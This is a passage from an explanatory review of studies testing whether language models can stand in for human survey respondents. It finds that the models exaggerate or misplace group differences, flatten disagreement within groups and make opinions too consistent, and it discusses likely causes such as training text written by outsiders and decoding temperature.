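| Accuracy of the four models | 49.6% to 58.7% | 17.0% to 24.9% |
| Median stereotyping index | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.14 |

On American attitudes, the best models only tied with the lookup table, and logistic regression beat them all with 62.2%. On values, all four models did far worse than the table. Many of the values questions have ten-point scales, which make an exact match difficult, but the table still did better when near misses got credit. The best model missed by 1.83 points on average and the table by 1.74.

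The comparison somewhat favors the lookup table, which had thousands of real answers to the same questions. Nobody can build such a table for questions that no survey has included, where simulated respondents would be most useful. Still, the comparison shows that the models' knowledge of these groups was less useful than an ordinary table of past results.

The models did much better on the overall distribution of answers, especially when they gave probabilities. With probabilities, their average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real distribution (where 0 means identical) was 0.011 to 0.023 on American attitudes. On values, it was 0.037 to 0.046 for three of the models. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, failed to produce a usable answer 85% of the time. These are good results, and they may be good enough for anyone who wants only a national total.

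The same models overstated the importance of demographics. The median stereotyping index (the model's η² minus the human η²) was positive for every model with both kinds of prompt. However, the medians are modest, and the lowest could be largely due to the small samples.

In the extreme cases, political views explain 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers about gender roles, compared with about 10% among real Americans. For confidence in banks, they explain as much as 67% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with about 1.5% among real people. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven categories of political view.

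The results for countries are harder to judge. The survey covers 63 countries, but the models answered each values question for only about 91 simulated people. With one or two people per country, chance alone would make country seem to explain a great deal of the variation in answers.

More capable models did not exaggerate less. Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku on both surveys, and the larger Llama model had the highest median index of any model on the values survey under the single-answer prompt.

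### From wrong gaps to wrong decisions

Chen and colleagues also asked what would happen if someone acted on the simulated answers, such as a company aiming a campaign at the group that feels most strongly about an issue. For each question and each way of dividing people, such as by education or political views, the researchers calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale. They then compared the groups with the highest and lowest shares, both in the model's answers and in those of real people.

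Sonnet's gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on American attitudes and 2.5 times on values. Across all four models, the typical ratio ranged from 1.3 to 4.7. Sonnet ranked the wrong group highest in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the values cases. In 28% of the values cases, it showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 or less. For Haiku and the larger Llama model, this happened in up to 41%.

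One of these cases was a question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure everyone is provided for. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while the model's versions of those groups differed by 74 points. A political campaign that relied on the model would tailor its message by education even though real people's answers barely differ by education.

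The typical figures are less reliable than this example because small samples tend to exaggerate the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups. Suppose that exactly 20% of people in each of seven groups have great confidence in banks, and that a model answers for 14 people per group. Even if the simulated people answered just as real people do, chance would put the highest and lowest groups almost 30 points apart on average. Chance could therefore have produced some of the splits that Chen and colleagues count as false. The study lacks a control that applies the same calculation to a sample of 100 real people.

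If the real groups hardly differ, a company also loses little by picking the second highest. And when there are many groups, choosing wrongly half the time is still better than guessing, since a random pick from seven would be wrong 86% of the time.

### Party differences in newer models

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, supplied that control and tested more recent models. They used three American surveys on subjects such as climate policy, abortion and federal spending, and compared real respondents both with the models and with other respondents from the same surveys. The two human samples produced nearly the same gap between Democrats and Republicans, with a ratio between 0.98 and 1.09.

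Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol answered as personas that included age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The gaps between groups were 1.4 to 2.2 times as large in the models' answers as in people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. This second ratio is larger partly because personas from the same party also gave more similar answers than people from the same party did.

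If γ is the same for both parties, a gap 1.4 to 2.2 times too large corresponds to a γ between 0.2 and 0.6. Most of the means Jeoung and colleagues found are higher. The newer models may exaggerate less, but the task is also different. A model asked to answer as one Republican voter is less likely to confuse voters with the party's leaders than a model asked to place "Republicans" on a scale.

Bang and colleagues also found that the simulated people followed their party across issues that have little to do with each other. Among real Americans, for instance, opinions on climate policy and on health care for veterans are only loosely related. Correlations between such issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong among the simulated people as among real ones. A simulated Democrat who holds one typical Democratic opinion is therefore much too likely to hold the others.

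GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme model on every measure, with a party gap 2.2 times the human one. But it took only one of the surveys and answered all 14 questions at once, whereas the other models answered each question separately. Seeing the questions together might make a model's answers more consistent, so the result doesn't show that stronger models exaggerate more, only that exaggeration didn't end with the models of 2023 and 2024.

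### Race, gender, income and age

Exaggeration is easiest to expect with political party, since people exaggerate party differences themselves and politicians have reasons to emphasise them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, studied musical taste instead. They took 9,249 respondents to a 2012 survey of Americans' participation in the arts, who had said whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as each respondent many times, producing 554,940 simulated respondents in all.

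For each kind of music, Ma and colleagues estimated how much gender, race, income and age affect the chance of liking it when the other traits are equal. They also estimated how far the models' results differed from the human results. The table gives some of the differences, in percentage points. A positive number means women like the music more than men, or white people like it more than others.

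| Music | Comparison | Real difference | Simulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals | Women and men | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| Country | Women and men | +5.4 | +0.8 |
| Hip-hop | Women and men | +1.5 | −1.6 |
| Bluegrass | White people and others | +12.2 | +49.9 |
| Reggae | White people and others | −3.9 | −40.4 |
| Gospel | White people and others | −12.9 | −6.1 |
| Electronic | White people and others | +1.6 | −13.6 |
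| Pop | White people and others | +7.5 | −16.5 |

The model greatly exaggerates real differences in who likes Broadway musicals, bluegrass and reggae. In the model's results, women are 56 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, while the real difference is 11 points.

But the formula with a positive γ can't explain the rest of the table, because it can only enlarge a real difference. The models nearly erased women's greater liking for country music, produced a racial difference for electronic music that doesn't exist, and reversed the racial difference for pop. Several of these errors matched a familiar stereotype. For example, women are slightly more likely than men to enjoy hip-hop, but the models predicted that men were more likely to enjoy it.

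The models also linked taste to income more strongly than the survey did. Among the real respondents, income had almost no connection with liking classical music, jazz or opera after accounting for their other traits, but in the simulated sample, richer people liked all three more. Ma and colleagues compare this to the mid-twentieth-century division between high and low culture, which American audiences have since largely abandoned.

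The models exaggerated young people's preference for alternative rock about twentyfold, but understated older people's preference for classic rock by more than half.

Some of the smaller differences arise because the simulated people were too likely to say they liked a genre. While 51% of the real respondents liked classic rock, 95% to 99% of the simulated ones did, and groups can't differ much when nearly everyone says yes. The same applies to gospel, which 26% of real people and 76% to 89% of simulated people liked. A model's general tendency to agree can therefore hide a stereotype that would be visible on another question.

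The study tested models from early 2025 and covers one subject in one country. It is useful because it uses real respondents and measures the size and direction of each difference separately. It finds that the models exaggerate race and gender differences, but the amount of exaggeration is far from constant, so dividing by a single factor would not correct it.

In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes of 50 groups, each defined by a combination of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and historically privileged groups, such as white heterosexual men, more positively. The models' accuracy also varied with the groups' race, disability, nationality, language and socioeconomic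 status.

This widens the gap in how favourably different groups come across. The models were describing the groups, not answering as their members, so the result is not evidence about what those members think. People may also soften their answers when a researcher asks them to rate minorities, so the human ratings may understate the stereotypes people hold. Even so, a researcher who replaced the 193 people with these models would conclude that prejudice is stronger than the people's answers suggest.

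### Differences that models shrink or put in the wrong place

Other studies have found models that do not exaggerate group differences, including the base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested. Even among chat models, one can exaggerate the differences while another understates them.

In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) had five models choose friends for 100 personas built from real American survey respondents. The respondents had reported, on a five-point scale, how many of their friends and family were Democrats and how many were Republicans. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave the personas more friends from their own party and fewer from the other than the respondents had reported. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest errors, at more than one point on the scale.

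Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B generally gave everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. This is a bias against one group rather than an exaggerated division between two groups, but readers of a study that reported only the average error might mistake one for the other.

The evidence that models separate the parties too much is also weaker than it first appears. The survey asked about friends and family together, and people do not choose their relatives, so respondents might have reported more contact with the other party than if it had asked only about friends. The models, by contrast, chose freely from a list of strangers.

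Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the idea that models generally exaggerate differences between groups, in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They used three human datasets, covering political opinions, moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare, and the appeal of websites. They defined groups by up to four traits, such as age, education, religion and country, and selected pairs of groups that disagree strongly. For each pair, they measured how far apart the two groups' answers were in the human data and in a model's answers.

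Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared how much pairs of groups differ in reality with how much they differ in models' simulated answers, and found weak or negative correlations. The highest was 0.30, for a base model on political opinions. GPT-4o scored −0.37 on websites, and Llama 3.2 90B about −0.30 on moral dilemmas. They conclude that models often simulate very similar answers for groups with large real differences.

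A correlation alone can't show that models exaggerate differences, because it ignores the size of those differences. A model that tripled every gap would have a correlation of 1, and one that produced enormous gaps between the wrong groups could have a negative correlation. Selecting only pairs that disagree strongly also makes a high correlation harder to achieve, since the real differences vary less among those pairs than across all pairs. Groups defined by four traits can also be so narrow that some of the largest human differences probably come from small samples.

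The low correlations still make the models a poor guide to where real groups disagree most. They fit the music results, in which models greatly enlarged some differences and shrank or reversed others. GPT-4o's correlation was −0.37, which means that the pairs of groups it separated most tended to be those that disagreed less in reality.

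## Evidence that models lose disagreement within groups

Measuring how much disagreement a model loses within a group requires knowing how much real people with the same background differ. The matched European respondents in the study by Suchecki and Florès allow that comparison. The researchers described 500 respondents from each of 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 facts about each person: their country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and the importance they attached to 21 values such as tradition, wealth and equal treatment. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion, one at a time and without seeing their earlier answers.

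The profile explained 19% of the variation in people's answers and about 70% in the models', but such shares also rise when answers vary less overall. Suchecki and Florès therefore also put everything on a human scale, where 1 is the total variance of people's answers to a question:

explained variance in human units = share explained × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

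The table gives averages over the 15 questions.

| | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

For people, the middle column covers everything that makes someone's answers differ from those of others with the same profile, including personal history, mood on the day and mistakes. GPT-5-mini's answers have less than a fifth of this variation and Gemini's about a third. Gemini's variation probably comes from ways of combining the 31 facts that a simple regression misses. It doesn't reflect disagreement among similar people, because the researchers ran Gemini at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so two people with identical profiles would get identical answers.

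Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. On whether children should learn obedience, the profile alone produced 1.22 times as much variation in the models' answers as the total variation in people's answers. Following rules, one of the 21 values, accounts for two-thirds of what the profile explains in GPT-5-mini's answers to that question. A model can therefore produce plenty of disagreement among women, for example, if the prompts describe women with different values, but it loses the disagreement that the descriptions don't predict.

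When asked how interested they were in politics, 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's answered "quite interested", compared with 33% of real people. One real person in five said they were not at all interested, but only about one simulated person in a thousand did.

### The typical answer instead of a person's answer

Suchecki and Florès conclude that the models give roughly the answer expected from someone with a given profile. Suppose 100 people share a profile, and their answers on a scale from 0 to 10 average 6 but range from 1 to 10. A survey that picks one of them at random might get a 2, but a model that gives the expected answer gives 6 for all of them. That matches the group's average, but it is four points off for the person who answered 2, and it loses the range of opinion within the group. A yes-or-no question has no answer in between, so the closest a model can come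 to the expected answer is the more common one.

To test this, the researchers used real people's answers to estimate the expected answer for each profile, leaving out the person they were predicting. They calculated how closely three sets of answers followed these estimates, and how closely the models' answers followed those of the matched individuals.

| | Correlation with the expected answer | Correlation with the matched person |
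|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The models' answers match the typical answers more closely than individual people's do, but the models predict any particular person's answers poorly. The second column is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because even the estimates based on real answers correlated only 0.44 with individuals. If a model has only a person's profile to go on, its correlation with that person should be roughly its correlation with the expected answer multiplied by 0.44. That gives 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to the observed correlations.

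The models are also only partly right about typical answers. A correlation of 0.59 means that Gemini's answers share about a third of their variation with the human expected answers. The profile explains about 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers, so only about half of what Gemini derives from the profile follows the human pattern. The averages were also off by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini on a typical question. Both models overstated people's interest in politics, worry about climate change and willingness to see others as helpful. "Good averages" therefore means that the models predict fairly well which kinds of people will score higher than others, but predict the scores themselves less well.

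Suchecki and Florès also report that, after they subtracted these errors in the averages, the models' answers were closer to the expected answers than people's own answers were. The mean squared distance was 0.59 for Gemini, 0.43 for GPT-5-mini and 0.81 for people. This is weaker support for their reading than the correlations, because a model that ignored the profile and gave everyone the overall human average would be even closer, at about 0.2.

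GPT-5-mini can give different answers to the same prompt, but asking it again recovers little of the missing disagreement. It answered all 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. Two answers to the same prompt were identical 70.5% of the time. The variance between repeats was 0.098 in human units, which is 12% of the 0.808 variance in people's answers that the profile leaves unexplained.

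A model's repeated answers also differ at random, whereas differences between people often last. Someone who trusts strangers less than others with the same profile will often still do so next month, and may be warier in other ways too. Random differences between answers don't represent a person with a settled view, and averaging many repeats only brings the result closer to the model's typical answer.

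### Less variety on every question

The European profiles included 21 personal values, but most silicon samples use only demographic facts. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) gave GPT-5.4 fourteen such facts about each of 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey. The model answered eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce, theft and euthanasia are justifiable.

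They did this in two ways. In slow sampling, which most researchers use, the model gets one question or a small block of questions at a time, with the persona repeated in each prompt. In fast sampling, it answers the whole questionnaire at once. They ran each method 30 times per person, producing 60,360 simulated respondents per method.

GPT-5.4's average answers were moderately accurate, with a typical error of 0.40 human standard deviations for slow sampling and 0.37 for fast sampling. It matched the spread of people's answers much less well, and its answers varied less than people's on all 27 questions with both methods. On average, slow sampling kept 24% of the human standard deviation and fast sampling kept 23%. Slow sampling kept only about a tenth of the human variance.

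Answers to eight questions did not vary at all. For example, every simulated Singaporean gave theft, bribery and terrorism the lowest possible rating. Opinions on homosexuality kept the most variation, with 70% of the human standard deviation under slow sampling, or about half the variance. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that Singaporeans are divided on this subject. If so, the loss of disagreement depends partly on whether a model has learned that an issue is controversial.

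A tenth is far less than the 62% and 87% of the variance that the models kept in the European study. The surveys, questions and models all differ, but the personas probably explain some of the gap. A model has much more basis for giving different answers for people of the same age, sex and religion when the personas also include how much each person values tradition or equality.

Fast sampling cost half as much and took 3 seconds per respondent instead of 20. The two methods lost almost the same amount of variety, so asking questions separately is unlikely to be the cause of the loss.

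### Opinions that fit together too well

Disagreement within a group also depends on how people combine their opinions. For example, two people may agree on immigration but disagree about religion. If a model's answers to different questions are more strongly correlated than real people's, its sample will contain fewer combinations of opinions, even when the answers to each question vary as much as they should.

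Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns it takes to describe a set of answers. For k questions it can be written as

effective dimensions = k² / (sum of all squared correlations between the questions)

where the sum includes each question's correlation of 1 with itself and counts every other pair twice. If the 15 questions were unrelated, the result would be 225/15, or 15. If every answer could be predicted perfectly from any other, it would be 225/225, or 1.

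People's answers had 9.67 effective dimensions, compared with 5.03 for Gemini's and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's. These figures correspond to a typical correlation between answers to two questions, ignoring sign, of about 0.20 for people and 0.37 for the models. A simulated person's opinions are therefore much easier to predict from one another than a real person's.

One likely reason is that the models rely on the same few values for many questions. Personal values account for 37% of what the profile explains in people's answers, but 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. Country accounts for 32% in people's answers and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. The models give the most weight to facts that sound relevant. For example, one question asks whether a person feels responsible for reducing climate change. How much the person cares about nature accounts for 62% of what the profile explains in GPT-5-mini's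 answers, but 25% in people's own answers, where country explains more.

Barrie and Cerina (2026) found a similar pattern in a much broader comparison. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, they compared answers from 28 language models with Americans' answers to 52 questions in the 2024 General Social Survey. They measured constraint, political scientists' term for how strongly a person's opinions depend on one another. One of their measures is the share of variation in all the answers that a single underlying dimension can explain.

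Constraint was substantially higher in the models than among people. Controlling for the personas' demographic traits reduced it for both, but far more for the models, so much of the excess consistency came from those traits. The models also put too much weight on the main dimension of opinion and missed weaker patterns. If the main dimension is left-right, these might include people who are left-wing on the economy but conservative on moral questions. The result agrees with Bang and colleagues' finding that simulated Americans follow their party across issues that real people treat as largely separate.

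The Singapore study is a partial exception. GPT-5.4 made moral opinions slightly too consistent with each other but made opinions on immigration less consistent than they really are. Its answers on immigration may have varied too little to correlate much. In both areas, it was often wrong about which opinions go together.

### Real people with no simulated counterpart

A correlation describes two questions at a time, so it can't show whether a sample contains people like the ones in the survey. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole people instead. They treated each person as a list of 100 answers and measured the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For every real person they found the nearest simulated person, and then the nearest other real person. Their respondent coverage gap is

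coverage gap = distance to the nearest simulated person / distance to the nearest other real person

where each distance is the one that 95% of real people fall within. A gap of 1 means that the simulated sample represents people as well as a second human sample would. A higher number means that it leaves some of them without a close counterpart.

They tested six models on American respondents to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, in hundreds of groups whose members shared up to eight traits. They also simulated people without a language model, in two main ways. One drew each answer separately from the group's real answers to that question, so the same simulated person might give a devout answer to one question and an atheist's answer to the next. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions.

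| | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Separate random draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer at random from the right distribution. The comparison favours the two statistical methods, random draws and the copula, because they used answers from the same people they were meant to represent. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore also adjusted the models' answers until the percentages for each question matched the human ones. This reduced the gap to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the first survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the second. The models then did better than the random draws but still worse than the copula. Wrong percentages therefore explain part of the gap, and wrong combinations of answers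 explain at least some of the rest.

Models missed real people in two ways, which the researchers distinguished by also measuring how far each simulated person was from the nearest real one. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people clustered around typical sets of answers. They were closer to real people than real people are to each other, but many real people had no simulated person close to them. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4-nano produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample.

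Larger samples narrowed the gaps only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people per group instead of 100, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the random draws reached 1.00. The stronger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the random draws on the election survey, but their simulated people's answers also clustered more closely around typical ones.

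### People who don't fit their group's usual position

If models give typical answers, they should do worst on people whose views are unusual for a group they belong to. For example, GPT-3 poorly predicted how independents voted.

Black Republicans are a harder case, because their race and their party suggest different opinions. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had about 30 models answer 30 policy questions as each of 17,673 respondents to a 2021 survey of American voters. They conclude that performance "deteriorates substantially" for less common groups and give Black Republicans as an example. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and its figures for these groups come only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. The table shows how far that model's estimate of support for a policy was from the real figure, and for what share of the policies it correctly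 predicted the majority's position.

| Group | Respondents | Average error, in points | Right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |

The model's errors were slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for Republicans in general, but it identified what most Black Republicans want on only 15 of the 30 policies, which is no better than guessing. This can happen if Black Republicans are more evenly divided, because an error of the same size then more often puts the predicted majority on the wrong side. The sample includes only 121 Black Republicans, so the percentages measured for them could be off by as much as nine points, and some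 of the majorities are uncertain. The table is therefore only weak evidence for the claim about rare groups.

The study by Shor and colleagues gives much clearer evidence about larger groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed Republican opinion by almost 30 points on average, but its error for the whole country was only about 10 because its mistakes about different groups partly cancelled out. The median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats in every model the study tested. The models also relied heavily on party to predict opinions, which would give them little basis for predicting the views of members who disagree with their party.

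The estimates were also unstable. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points when the prompt listed the same person's traits in 100 random orders.

Other studies have found larger errors in small or unusual groups. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho (2026) reports that adding a persona changed the results little for most questions but distorted them disproportionately for a few questions and for underrepresented subgroups. Adding a persona could move error from one group to another without reducing it. Lam and colleagues describe an earlier study in Singapore by Tan and colleagues, in which silicon sampling was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), Liu and colleagues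 found in 2024 that bias can grow when a persona combines traits that rarely occur together in real surveys.

In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), the survey company Verasight reports that its simulated figures for Donald Trump's approval rating were off by about 4 points nationally but by more than 10 points on average within subgroups. Some of that difference is inevitable because the company compared the models with a survey of 1,500 people, and a subgroup of 150 has a margin of error of about eight points even when real people answer.

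These results concern small groups, which are not quite the same as people who disagree with their group. Middle-aged Malay Singaporeans may think much like other Malays, and a model could fail on them just because its training data contains little about them. Testing whether a model misses disagreement within a group requires comparing members who hold different views, as the vote data for independents and the matched European profiles do.

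### How much of the lost disagreement is noise

Not all the disagreement in a survey is worth reproducing, because people misread questions, choose the wrong option or give answers they would change a week later. A model that leaves out such answers has not lost any real disagreement. In the Singapore survey, the average rating for whether theft is justifiable was 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the standard deviation was 1.11, so at least a few people must have chosen much higher numbers. Some of them may have misread the scale.

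Suchecki and Florès tested whether noise could explain their main result. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people and not random error. No profile can predict random error, so one can estimate how much of the real variation it explains by dividing:

corrected share explained = observed share explained / reliability

If half of the variation in people's answers is noise, the reliability is 0.5 and the profile explains 38% of the real variation, not 19%. With a reliability of 0.7, it explains 27%. When the researchers made the same correction for GPT-5-mini, using its repeated answers to measure its consistency, its figure rose from 73% to 88%.

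The researchers had only one answer from each person to each question, so they had to assume values for the reliability of people's answers. The difference between people and GPT-5-mini remains at any plausible value. For a typical question, reliability would have to fall to 0.22 before the difference disappeared, which means more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers would be noise. Even on the question where noise could most easily explain the difference, reliability would have to fall to 0.33.

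The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much real disagreement the model loses. The profile leaves 0.808 of the variance in human answers unexplained. With a reliability of 0.7, subtracting 0.30 for noise leaves about 0.51, which is lasting disagreement among people with the same profile. GPT-5-mini has 0.147 of unexplained variance, and subtracting 0.098 for random variation between repeated answers leaves about 0.05, a tenth of the human amount.

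Noise in survey answers is a more serious objection to the finding that models' opinions are too consistent. Random errors weaken the correlations between questions, so people's opinions look less consistent than they are. Suchecki and Florès did not correct the effective dimensions for this. If every question has a reliability of 0.7, dividing the correlations by 0.7 reduces the human figure from 9.7 dimensions to about 7. The same correction with GPT-5-mini's own reliability reduces its figure from 5.3 to about 4. If human reliability is 0.5, the human figure falls to about 4.7 and most of the difference disappears. The excess consistency that Barrie and Cerina measured could shrink for the same reason. They resampled the survey's respondents to allow for chance in who took part, but that doesn't remove errors from the answers.

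The coverage gap is less vulnerable to random errors in real people's answers, though they still affect it. They make people's answers differ more from each other, which increases the human distance that Kumagae and Kaneko divide by. In Singapore, random errors would have to make up about nine-tenths of the variance in people's answers to explain GPT-5.4's entire coverage gap.

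## Where the distortion comes from

### Text about a group and text by its members

A language model first learns about groups from text, mostly from the web, that rarely states who wrote it. When a sentence does name an identity, as in "the Asian person", it is usually about members of the group, and outsiders may well have written it. Wang and colleagues argue that a model told to speak as a member of a group will therefore often repeat what outsiders say about that group, which is how they explain misportrayal.

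To compare the models with both members of each group and outsiders, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, and disability. In July and August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to Llama 2 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling each model to answer as someone with a given identity. They collected 100 answers per group from each source. The questions covered what life is like for members of the group, political issues such as immigration, and rating tasks.

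Because most of the answers were free text, the researchers used six measures of similarity. For each model answer, one measure found the insider answer and the outsider answer closest in meaning, then compared the two distances. Another used the answers' positions on a five-point scale. Before measuring similarity, the researchers deleted words that named the identity, so that a phrase like "as a woman" couldn't determine the result. With four models and six measures, each question gave 24 comparisons.

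When asked what life is like, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White personas, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary personas. On the two political questions together, their answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary personas, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White personas. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because all six measures score the same answers.

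Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so text that calls someone White often comes from other people. Others also frequently discuss nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. This hypothesis fits the results, but the researchers did not check who wrote the relevant training text.

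They came closest to testing this hypothesis in an experiment with names. Web text often carries its author's name but seldom the author's race, so if missing information about authors is the problem, a name should bring a model's answers closer to those of real group members than a label does. The researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names for each of four groups. For Black men and women, the names often brought the answers closer to those of real members, though not all the way, and not for Black men on Llama 2. Names made less difference for White men and women. The result supports the hypothesis, but a name is also a weaker hint of race than a label, so it may simply lead a model to write less about race.

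Wang and colleagues consider misportrayal harmful because it continues a history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. For example, relatives and carers of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves have preferred accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to simulate blindness instead of asking blind people. The objection is strongest for questions that only a member of the group can answer from experience, such as what it is like to be blind. It is weaker for labelling toxic comments, where the study found no misportrayal and Wang and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes be a reasonable substitute. They add that some of their concerns would remain even if models became accurate, because anyone who replaces people with a model is still choosing which people to leave out.

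### What the training objective rewards

The same study found that all four models flattened nearly every group, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points of a five-point scale. When asked what it is like to be nonbinary, the models kept describing how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Human participants varied more; one used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as nonbinary.

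Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which is to reduce log loss (cross-entropy) when predicting text. They argue that this rewards more likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers. Li and colleagues' similar "accuracy-optimization hypothesis" holds that models lose minority opinions mainly because giving the most common answer is the best way to be accurate, and only partly because the training text over-represents some views.

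The trouble with both arguments is that always giving the most common answer maximises accuracy but does not minimise log loss. Suppose that a share p of a group supports a policy and a model gives support a probability of q. Then

expected log loss = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. For group A, where 60% support the policy, the expected loss is 0.67 if the model puts support at 60%, 0.98 if it puts it at 90%, and 1.85 if it puts it at 99%. Training on log loss therefore moves the model towards the true proportions rather than a caricature. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes matching the distribution of the training text as the explicit goal of this stage. It also notes that base models are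 well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give match how often things occur in text.

The objective alone therefore can't explain flattening. The three main candidates for an additional cause are missing information about authors, the way a model's probabilities become answers, and later tuning.

When a model lacks information about who wrote a text, its best possible prediction matches the text, which may not match the group. Suppose that members of A write half of the text about A's views on the policy and outsiders write the other half. Members express support 60% of the time, but outsiders attribute support to A 90% of the time. A model that learned this text perfectly would give support a probability of 75%. Suppose also that B's real support is 45%, but outsiders, who again write half of the text, attribute support to B only 20% of the time. The model would give B 32.5%.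 The gap between the groups would grow from 15 points to 42.5, and the dissenters in A would shrink from 40% to 25%, without any fault in the training objective.

The same lack of information could also make groups look too similar. If a label reveals little about who is speaking, a model may mix in text by everyone else, which pulls both groups towards the overall average. This may be one reason the base models tested by Grief-Albert and colleagues produced differences between groups only about 70% as large as those in real answers.

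The second possible source of distortion is decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into an answer. Its main setting is temperature, written T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model assigns 60% to "support" and 40% to "oppose", it will answer "support" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and every time at 0. At a temperature of 0, even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would therefore caricature a group by always giving its most common answer.

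Statistical models lose variety in the same way when they give a single best guess. Ku and colleagues trained a random forest on a Taiwanese election survey, and its predictions had 72% of the standard deviation of people's answers. A logistic regression that used only demographic facts kept 38%. Three language models kept between 67% and 85%, though their prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question, which may have helped. So at least some of the flattening comes from asking for one best guess per person and would occur with any method.

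But decoding can't explain most of the flattening in language models. Wang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, where decoding should not change the proportions of different answers. When they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its wording became as varied as people's only because the text had stopped making sense, and its answers still varied less in meaning.

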